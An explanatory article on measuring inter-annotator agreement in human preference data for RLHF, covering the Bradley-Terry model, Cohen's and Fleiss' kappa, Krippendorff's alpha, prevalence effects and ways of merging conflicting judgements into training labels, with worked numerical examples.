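# Inter-annotator agreement as a quality criterion for human feedback data

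## Human feedback data and why annotators judge the same items

Human feedback data records people's judgements of what a language model has written. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. For example, it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore pay people, called annotators, to compare the model's answers, and then adjust the model towards the answers that the annotators prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

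Annotators often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. It reports that the annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different annotators give the same judgement on the same item, is the usual check on the quality of feedback data. Whether 73% is a good result depends on why the remaining judgements differ, which cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

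### From a prompt to a trained model

The basic unit of the data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses. An annotator judges which response is better. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert shows a pair in which two chatbots responded to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhymed couplets, and its goldfish finds endless wonders in a small bowl. The other has looser lines, a joke about a three-second memory and a hope of fresh fish flakes. Neither poem is wrong. If a prompt instead asks for 17 times 24 and the responses are 408 and 398, anyone with a calculator can check that the first is correct.

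Developers can even build pairs like the calculation without an annotator. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that a program can use a correct answer to a mathematics problem as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Human judgement matters most for prompts like the poem, which users send often. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

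To compare the two goldfish poems for RLHF, an annotator would typically read the prompt, both poems and a set of written instructions, then pick a winner. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had annotators mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Training usually uses only which response won. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The choice is always relative, so an annotator may have to pick the better of two dull poems or the less wrong of two wrong sums.

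Developers then use thousands of such choices to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Training raises the scores of responses that annotators chose relative to those they rejected. The reward model can then score poems that no annotator has read.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model was trained on only a certain kind of text and its scores may be unreliable on other text. If most annotators preferred the couplets, the reward model may score rhyme highly, and the language model may then write couplets for everyone, including people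 who would have preferred the other poem. This problem doesn't arise with the calculation, because everyone who asks for 17 times 24 wants the same answer, 408.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to about 73% when A's score is 1 higher than B's and about 88% when it is 2 higher, and falls to about 27% when A's score is 1 lower.

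In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea. Assume that each response has a positive strength p, and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) allows the score r to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives the formula above. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

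Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen poem scores 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The formula contains no term for the annotator. It gives each response one quality score and assumes that all annotators judge on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, makes this assumption explicit and notes that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

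The assumption can hide a split between groups of annotators. Suppose half the annotators like couplets, and for them the rhymed goldfish poem scores 2 higher than the other poem. The other half like looser verse, and for them it scores 2 lower. In each half, 88% pick the poem that half prefers. Overall, the votes split evenly, so the best-fitting difference in score is zero. The result would be the same if everybody found the two poems equally good or clicked at random.

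A common fix, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the difference in scores by a number for each annotator that is larger for people whose choices follow the shared ordering more closely. The formula can then give less weight to careless annotators. But it still assumes a single ordering, so a thoughtful reader who dislikes rhyme would look much like someone who was not paying attention.

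Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) raise further doubts about the formula in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. They observe that it came from matching players in games, and that it is unclear why it should suit language models, where annotators compare any given response with few others. Lambert calls it a "useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems fair because it worked in early RLHF and developers kept it.

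### Why several people judge the same pair

Annotators of human feedback data mostly do not judge the same items. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most of their comparisons because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues did the same, but drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare people's answers.

They used that overlap, along with comparisons they judged themselves, to manage the annotators. They hired annotators who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, showed them cases where they had disagreed, and dismissed the weakest performers. Overlap can also improve the data directly. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three annotators, a simple form of majority voting, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%.

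Ouyang and colleagues suggest that repeated judgements could also help find the examples where annotators disagree and where "a single model is unlikely to align to all of them". This use treats disagreement as information about what people want, whereas screening annotators and pooling their votes treat it as a fault to remove.

Agreement became a quality check because most such tasks have no answer key. A developer can mark an annotator right or wrong on the calculation, but not on the poem. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, sets out the usual reasoning. Written guidelines are supposed to define a correct answer for each item, but the annotators' own work is the only record of those answers. Researchers therefore check whether the process gives the same results when they repeat it with different people, because one person might remember an earlier answer. If the results are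 consistent on a sample, a single annotator can do the rest.

Artstein adds that for this reasoning to work, the annotators must follow written guidelines and work independently. The figures from Stiennon and colleagues show why independence matters. Their researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, partly because of the discussion itself.

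Researchers had annotators judge the same items before RLHF existed. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, recalls that dialogue researchers once showed examples of their own interpretations and left readers to decide whether they were plausible. By the 1990s, researchers were beginning to ask for evidence that other people could make the same judgements. Carletta proposed borrowing a statistic called kappa from content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories. Kappa, like the related statistic alpha, allows for agreement that arises by chance. This matters for preference data because two annotators who decided each pair by coin toss would still agree about half the time. Kappa quickly became the standard measure in computational linguistics.

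Disagreement between annotators appeared early in RLHF work on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. The hired annotators matched the authors 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Poor work may well explain some of that gap, but it is hard to say how much when the authors, whose choices set the standard, often disagreed themselves.

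Low agreement has since become an argument for using fewer human annotators. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) describes a shift towards using AI models as judges. Song cites findings that people agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn from their judgements. Outsiders do not know how the developers of the latest models balance human and AI judgements.

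### Reliability and validity

Agreement helps show whether the data are reliable, meaning that repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is a separate property, which a measurement has if it captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. It shows 72 kilograms every time a 70-kilogram person steps on it, and repeating the weighing will not reveal the error. The owner needs to weigh an object of known weight to find it.

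Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice. A possible example from RLHF is InstructGPT, which hedged too much, sometimes listing many possible answers to a question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward modesty about what the model knew. Annotators who followed that instruction faithfully would have agreed with each other more, but this would not have reduced the hedging.

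Artstein describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. It is necessary only if each item has one right answer. Two people can get different readings from a good scale because they weigh different amounts. Much of the argument about agreement is over whether annotators who judge the same poem differently also reflect a real difference between people, or whether their disagreement is measurement error, as when one person steps on a scale twice and gets two readings.

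### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose ten annotators judge the goldfish pair and split six to four. One explanation is error, since some of them may have been tired, skimmed the second poem or clicked the wrong button. For a split on the calculation, error is nearly the only explanation, because anyone who prefers 398 has made a mistake.

The task may also have been unclear. The prompt does not specify whether the poem is for a small child or a literary magazine, and the annotator usually cannot ask, because somebody else wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's reading of a prompt may differ from what its author intended. Instructions leave gaps too. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but told annotators there were no hard rules for trading them off against each other, so two careful people could apply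 the list and reach opposite answers.

Or the annotators may have understood the task, read both poems carefully, and preferred different ones. No amount of training or rewriting of instructions would remove this real difference in preference. How often it occurs depends on who the annotators are. The roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and another group might have split differently.

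Older work on agreement focused mostly on error and unclear tasks. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. Those two explanations make sense for labelling the grammatical or conversational role of a sentence, but they leave out differences in taste, such as a reader's preference for free verse. A developer can retrain or replace careless annotators and rewrite vague instructions. These remedies raise the agreement figure whatever the cause of the disagreement, but when they are applied to people with unusual tastes, they remove those people's preferences from the data.

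### Three positions on what to do

On one view, feedback data is good when independent annotators agree on it, and low agreement is a defect to fix before training. This view fits best where annotator error is the main problem.

A second view is that a label should match the judgement of someone who knows the subject, regardless of how many other people agree. Stiennon and colleagues partly followed this approach, defining a good summary by their own judgement and measuring annotators against it. Carletta was sceptical, arguing that in subjective tasks of this sort "there are no real experts", but allowed exceptions, such as checking a cheap method of annotation against a better and more expensive one.

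Preference pluralism is the view that training should represent people's differing preferences rather than merge them into one. Ouyang and colleagues raise the possibility of models that different groups could adjust to their own values. They also say that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and that somebody would still have to decide whose preferences to include.

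## How agreement is calculated

The 73% figure for InstructGPT is a percentage agreement, the simplest measure. With two annotators, it is the number of items they answered the same way divided by the number they both judged. With more annotators, a researcher can compare every pair of annotators on each item and report the share of comparisons that match.

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) calls simple percent agreement "clearly inadequate" because it makes no allowance for chance. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time with two responses but only a fifth of the time with five, so 73% agreement would be a much better result with five. Most alternatives subtract an estimate of chance agreement and differ mainly in how they make that estimate. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a comparison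 of 43 measures for unordered answers alone.

None of the formulas can show whether the annotators worked independently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement becomes "deceptively higher" when researchers pick annotators who know each other well, train them without documenting how, or let them settle doubts by consensus. The usual precaution is to calculate agreement before any discussion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media posts, reports the agreement between two annotators before they resolved their differences to produce the final labels.

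### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who sort the same items into unordered categories:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, both as proportions. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Cohen's version of chance keeps each annotator's own habits. It imagines that both people give each answer as often as they really did, but without looking at the items. To find P_e, multiply the two annotators' shares for each answer and add up the results. Suppose two annotators judge 100 preference pairs:

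| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| First annotator chose B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 37 + 36 = 73 of 100 pairs, so P_o is 0.73. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.51 for A plus 0.50 × 0.49 for B, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means the annotators achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

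When a two-way choice splits evenly, kappa equals 2P_o − 1, so it only restates percentage agreement on a different scale. For example, the 65% and 80% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers would give kappas of about 0.30 and 0.60 if their choices split evenly. Kappa becomes more informative, and more controversial, when the answers split unevenly.

Hayes and Krippendorff object to calculating chance agreement from how often each annotator chooses each label, as kappa does. If two annotators agree on 60 of 100 pairs and each chooses A 70 times, P_e is 0.58 and kappa is 0.05. If they still agree on 60 pairs but one chooses A 70 times and the other 30 times, P_e falls to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31. Yet the second case looks worse, because in all 40 disagreements the first annotator chose A and the second chose B. This could happen if the two had read the instructions differently.

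### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Each item needs the same number of answers, but they can come from different people. For each item, the calculation starts with the share of annotator pairings that match:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of annotators per item, n_ij is the number who gave answer j to item i, and Σ_j sums over all possible answers. If ten annotators split six to four on the goldfish poems, P_i is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.47. This means that 47% of the pairs of annotators agree, slightly less than the 50% expected on average if each annotator had tossed a coin.

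P_o is the average of P_i over all items. For chance, the calculation pools everyone's answers, finds the share p_j that each answer received, and adds up the squares:

P_e = Σ_j p_j²

The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Pooling reduces the oddity in the last example. One annotator chose A 70 times and the other 30 times, so their pooled share of A is one half. P_e is therefore 0.50 and the coefficient is 0.20, compared with 0.31 under Cohen's formula.

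### Krippendorff's alpha

Annotators skip items, leave projects or judge only part of a batch. Krippendorff's alpha copes with these gaps. It works for any number of annotators and, with a small change, for ordered answers and numbers. It counts disagreement where kappa counts agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three annotators judge five preference pairs, and the third skips one of them:

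| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | A | A | B | B | A |
| Second annotator | A | A | B | B | B |
| Third annotator | A | B | B | – | B |

There are 14 answers, 6 of them A and 8 of them B. Everyone who judged pairs 1, 3 and 4 agreed. On pair 2 the third annotator differs from the other two, so two of the three possible pairings of annotators disagree. The same is true of pair 5, where the first annotator is the odd one out. Each preference pair counts in proportion to the number of answers it received:

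D_o = (3 × 0 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2/3) / 14 = 4/14 = 0.286

For chance, imagine putting all 14 answers in a bag and drawing two without putting the first one back. The probability of drawing two different answers is

D_e = (6 × 8 + 8 × 6) / (14 × 13) = 96/182 = 0.527

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.286/0.527 = 0.46.

A coefficient that needs complete data would have to exclude pair 4, on which the two people who answered agreed. Alpha for the other four pairs is 0.39. Fleiss' kappa for the same four is 0.33 because it calculates chance agreement by drawing two answers with replacement, while alpha draws them without replacement. This difference becomes negligible in large datasets. Alpha also excludes any pair with only one answer, since there is no second answer to compare it with.

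Alpha can be close to zero even when percentage agreement looks acceptable. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two annotators agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095.

### Ordered answers and numerical ratings

In the formulas so far, every mismatch counts the same. That makes little sense on a scale, where "much better" is closer to "slightly better" than to "much worse". Weighted kappa deals with this for two annotators by giving each mismatch a weight:

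κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

O_ij is the share of items to which the first annotator gave answer i and the second gave answer j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, calculated as in Cohen's kappa from how often each annotator gives each answer. The weight w_ij is zero for a match. For a mismatch, it is usually the number of steps between the two answers (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights).

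Weighting disagreements by their size can change kappa greatly. In a medical example from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of patients, and ordinary kappa was 0.21. For the same diagnoses, kappa is 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. Landis and Koch also counted neighbouring classes as full agreement. This raised observed agreement to 86% and chance agreement from 28% to 65%, which gave a kappa of 0.60.

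Alpha handles ordered answers similarly, by replacing each mismatch with a squared distance. In another example from Krippendorff, four annotators judge 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible answers are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the answers are names of categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers. The gain depends on how far apart the mismatched answers are. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Most of their disagreements were one step apart, and alpha rose from 0.48 to 0.76 when the calculation took order into account.

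For numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary within an item. The simplest version is

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

Here k is the number of ratings per item, MSW is the average variance of the ratings within an item, and MSB is k times the variance of the items' average ratings. If the ratings had nothing to do with the items, MSB and MSW would be about equal and the ICC would be about zero, so an ICC of zero corresponds to chance-level agreement.

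The ICC differs from the more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures only linear association (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). Suppose one annotator scores three responses 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.60 because the second annotator scores every response one point higher.

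A variant of the ICC, (MSB − MSW) / MSB, measures the reliability of the average rating. For the same three responses it is 0.75. Averages are more reliable than single ratings because individual errors partly cancel out, so the two versions can differ widely for the same annotators. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, human annotators graded responses from 0 to 4. Alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, while the ICC for the average of a panel was 0.802. The panel figure is the relevant one if a developer will use only the averages, but it is a poor measure of the reliability of data in which one person judged each item.

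### Disagreement on a single item

The coefficients above describe a whole dataset. To find the items that divide people, researchers can use Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread:

H = −Σ p_k log₂(p_k)

Here p_k is the share of annotators who gave answer k to the item, and an answer that nobody gave contributes zero. For a choice between two responses, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and the six-to-four split on the goldfish poems gives 0.97. Entropy does not correct for agreement that occurs by chance.

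Measuring disagreement by the entropy of the votes requires more annotators per item than most feedback datasets have. When three annotators choose between two poems, the only possible values are 0 bits for a unanimous vote and 0.92 bits for a two-to-one vote. Even if the public were evenly divided between the poems, three people picked at random would all choose the same one a quarter of the time, and the measured disagreement would be zero.

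### When one answer is much more common

Safety labels are usually lopsided, because most responses are safe. Suppose two annotators label 200 responses:

| | Second annotator said safe | Second annotator said unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator said safe | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First annotator said unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

In this example, the two annotators agree on 170 of 200 responses, or 85%. Each annotator labels 90% of the responses "safe", so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. The annotators in the first example had a kappa of 0.46 with only 73% agreement.

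Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), scores for the form of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Weighted kappa was 0.91 on another measure in the same study, where the values were well spread out. Kappa was zero for some of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, where one annotator gave the same answer every time. This follows from the formula, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. If one person always says "correct" and the other says it 95% of the time, both are 95%.

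Some researchers conclude that kappa is the wrong tool for such data. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models in India, had people check translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Nearly all the translations were acceptable, so the study replaced kappa with a coefficient called PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa:

PABAK = (kP_o − 1) / (k − 1)

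Here k is the number of possible answers. The formula assumes that annotators answering at random would choose each answer equally often, regardless of how often they actually chose each one. With two possible answers, the result is the percentage agreement on a different scale, so the safety labels score 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70.

PABAK also depends on the number of available categories, including any that nobody uses. If the safety form had listed three more categories and neither annotator had picked them, the same labels would score 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff make this objection to Bennett's S, an older coefficient with the same formula.

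Gwet's AC1, another alternative, assumes that people guess only on hard items and that a lopsided split means few items are hard. For two possible answers, it sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the pooled share of one of them. Chance agreement for the safety labels is then only 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.82. The gap between kappa and AC1 is similar in real data. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

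Other researchers interpret the low kappa as real disagreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) compared three language models that annotated answers about treatment. In one category, agreement was high, which the study attributes to nearly every annotation being "false". It treats the low kappas as evidence that the models disagreed about which answers to flag.

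The safety table supports that reading. Each annotator flagged 20 responses as unsafe, but both flagged the same response in only 5 cases, compared with 2 expected by chance. For labels meant to find unsafe responses, 0.82 is therefore misleading, and 0.17 better reflects how weakly the annotators agree. The percentage is good enough when the purpose is to confirm that a batch of translations is mostly acceptable, as in *RupeeBias*.

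Kappa's weakness here is that it depends on a handful of items. If 10 of each annotator's 20 flags had matched the other's, agreement would have risen only from 85% to 90%, but kappa would have risen from 0.17 to 0.44. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for similar reasons. Reporting agreement separately for each answer is clearer. When one annotator called a response safe, the other agreed 92% of the time, compared with 25% when one called it unsafe.

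### What counts as high agreement

Researchers often describe their results with labels from Landis and Koch:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent. They wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary" but provided useful "benchmarks" for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They offered no evidence that data with a kappa of 0.61 were good enough for any particular use. Later researchers have used the labels well beyond that example. *RupeeBias* applies them to PABAK, which rates agreement on a two-way choice as "almost perfect" once annotators agree about 90% of the time, no matter how unevenly their answers are split between the two options.

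Krippendorff's limits are stricter. In his 2004 textbook on content analysis, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he writes that it is "customary to require" an alpha of at least 0.800. Where tentative conclusions are acceptable, 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit". He presents the higher figure as a convention, and neither number follows from the formula. Both come from content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the counts.

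The two sets of standards can lead to opposite conclusions. When preference labels are split evenly between the two options, an alpha of 0.667 requires about 83% agreement and 0.80 requires 90%. Annotators who agreed 73% of the time would fall well short of Krippendorff's lower limit, but Landis and Koch would call their agreement "moderate". *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for single grades, which is too low by Krippendorff's standard, and 0.802 for panel averages, which counts as good on a scale designed for the ICC.

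*Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* reprints Landis and Koch's labels for kappa values beside a slightly different set by another statistician, and says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. This seems right, since annotations used to decide whether to block a dangerous response probably need to meet a higher standard than those used to choose between two birthday poems.

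A threshold also needs enough data to be meaningful. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated the uncertainty in their newspaper example by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing judgements and recalculating alpha. The estimate was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70, and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. They add that testing whether agreement beats chance is beside the point, because data can pass easily and still be too unreliable to use. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, testing for a minimum alpha of 0.800 at the usual 5% significance level takes at least 139 judgements with two annotators and four equally common categories.

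### Ties, slight preferences and merged scales

Even with the same coefficient, the figure depends on which answers the annotators could give and what the researchers did with them afterwards. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses and say whether A or B is better, and whether it is much or slightly better:

| First annotator ↓ / Second annotator → | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
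|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| A slightly better | 7 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B slightly better | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| B much better | 1 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

A researcher could defend any of the following ways of measuring their agreement:

| Treatment | Pairs used | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require exactly the same answer | 100 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Record "slightly better" as a tie | 100 | 62% | 0.37 |
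| The same, with half credit when only one annotator has a tie | 100 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Merge the answers into A or B | 100 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Drop every pair that either annotator called "slightly better" | 28 | 93% | 0.86 |

Weighted kappa on the original four answers gives two more values, 0.45 with linear weights and 0.60 with quadratic weights. Landis and Koch's label for the same 100 pairs could therefore be anything from "fair" to "almost perfect". The percentage and kappa also rank the treatments differently, since giving half credit for ties produces a higher percentage than merging but a lower kappa. Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

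Training usually ignores the strength of a preference, so the merged figure is often the best description of the training labels. The 93% figure would be accurate for a dataset that left out the slight preferences, but it would be misleading as a measure of how often the annotators agree overall, because it covers only the 28 pairs on which both had a strong preference.

Published agreement figures from different datasets are not directly comparable, because developers may differ in whether they allow ties and in whether they collect pairs with an obvious winner or close calls. A fair comparison would require running the same calculation on each annotator's original answers from both datasets.

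The order in which responses are listed can change kappa. Suppose a developer always lists the newer model's response first, as A, and both annotators choose A about 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.68, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16. If the developer shuffled the order, A would win about half the time, chance agreement would fall to about 0.5, and the same judgements would give a kappa of 0.46. Kappa is lower with the fixed order because it then discounts the agreement expected from the annotators' shared preference for the newer model, rather than only the agreement expected from choosing at random.

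## How conflicting judgements become one training label

Training a reward model usually requires one winner for each preference pair, so a developer with several judgements of the same pair has to turn them into one label. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the usual label records A as the winner, just as it would if all five had preferred it. The developer could instead average the annotators' scores, discard the pair, or give some annotators more weight than others, so the same five judgements can lead to different labels.

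### Majority vote

A majority vote needs a rule for cases without a clear winner. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge answers about images, has three judgements for each pair of responses and lets annotators call a tie. It leaves out a pair if the three annotators gave three different answers or if most of them called a tie.

The rule for resolving split judgements can greatly affect the resulting labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 preference pairs. The two experts disagreed on about half the pairs, so their combined label often depended on the rule. When every split counted as a tie, the experts' label and the crowdworkers' label favoured opposite responses on 2.5% of pairs. When a split went to response A if either annotator had chosen it, and to B if one had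 chosen B and the other a tie, the figure was 29.8%. It was 9.2% on the 2,885 pairs where the annotators within each group agreed and no rule was needed.

These reversals did not change a ranking of six language models, because they mostly cancelled out in each model's average. Jha estimates that switching between the groups would change a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Such reversals may affect reward models more, because reward models learn from individual labels, but Jha did not train one to test this.

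### What voting gains if all disagreement is error

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

For the 73% agreement reported for InstructGPT, p is about 0.84. (The equation also has a solution at 0.16, which would mean that annotators were usually wrong.) A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

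P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Taking the majority of three votes would therefore cut the share of wrong labels from about 16% to 7%, and five votes would cut it to 3%. With three votes, most of the remaining errors would be in pairs that split two to one. A unanimous label would be right 99% of the time, but a two-to-one label only 84% of the time, the same as a single annotator's, because two opposing votes cancel out.

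Results from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check. Their annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies an individual accuracy p of about 0.83. If the researchers were equally accurate, a majority of three annotators should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% for the majority and 72% for a single annotator.

This close match does not show that the outvoted annotators made mistakes, because the arithmetic would be the same if 83% of people sincerely preferred one response in each pair and 17% the other. In that case, p would be the share of people who prefer the more popular response, and voting would make the label more likely to match the majority preference.

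The gain from voting is evidence against a different explanation, in which everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and opinion divides evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators would again agree 73% of the time, but voting would gain nothing, since the majority on a divided pair would be as arbitrary as a single vote. With three votes per pair, the rate of unanimity cannot distinguish this case from independent error, because it is 59.5% in both. With five votes it could, because about 42% of pairs would be unanimous under independent error and 49% under the even split.

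The assumption that annotators are equally accurate on every pair is also doubtful. On the hardest comparisons, where Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed only 65% of the time, the same calculation gives a p of 0.77, and a majority of three would be right 87% of the time. Voting would improve accuracy even less if annotators tended to make the same mistakes.

### Averaging scores

An average reflects how strongly annotators prefer one response. Suppose two annotators find the rhymed poem slightly better and a third finds the other poem much better. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores favour the rhymed poem, their scores are −1, −1 and 3. The rhymed poem wins a majority vote, but the average is 0.33, which favours the other poem. Averaging assumes that annotators mean the same thing by "much better", which may not be true.

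Developers often combine averaging with filtering. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 response pairs, each scored by three to five annotators on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Following the practice for the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, they removed any pair for which an annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They then averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. They published the pairs that rounded to zero but did not use them to train reward models.

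If five annotators gave scores of −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, the three closest would be 1, 1 and 2. Their average rounds to 1, so the label would record a slight preference for the second response. The average of all five scores is −0.2, which leans towards the first response. The three remaining scores all favour the second response, so the filtered data would not show that two annotators preferred the first.

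Filtering also affects the published agreement figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit the high value partly to removing outlying scores and pairs with large disagreements. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the original annotators agreed.

### Discarding pairs and annotators

Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with wide disagreement because they thought the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something important. Discarding a pair removes a bad label if an annotator overlooked a factual error, but removes evidence about what people like if the task was subjective.

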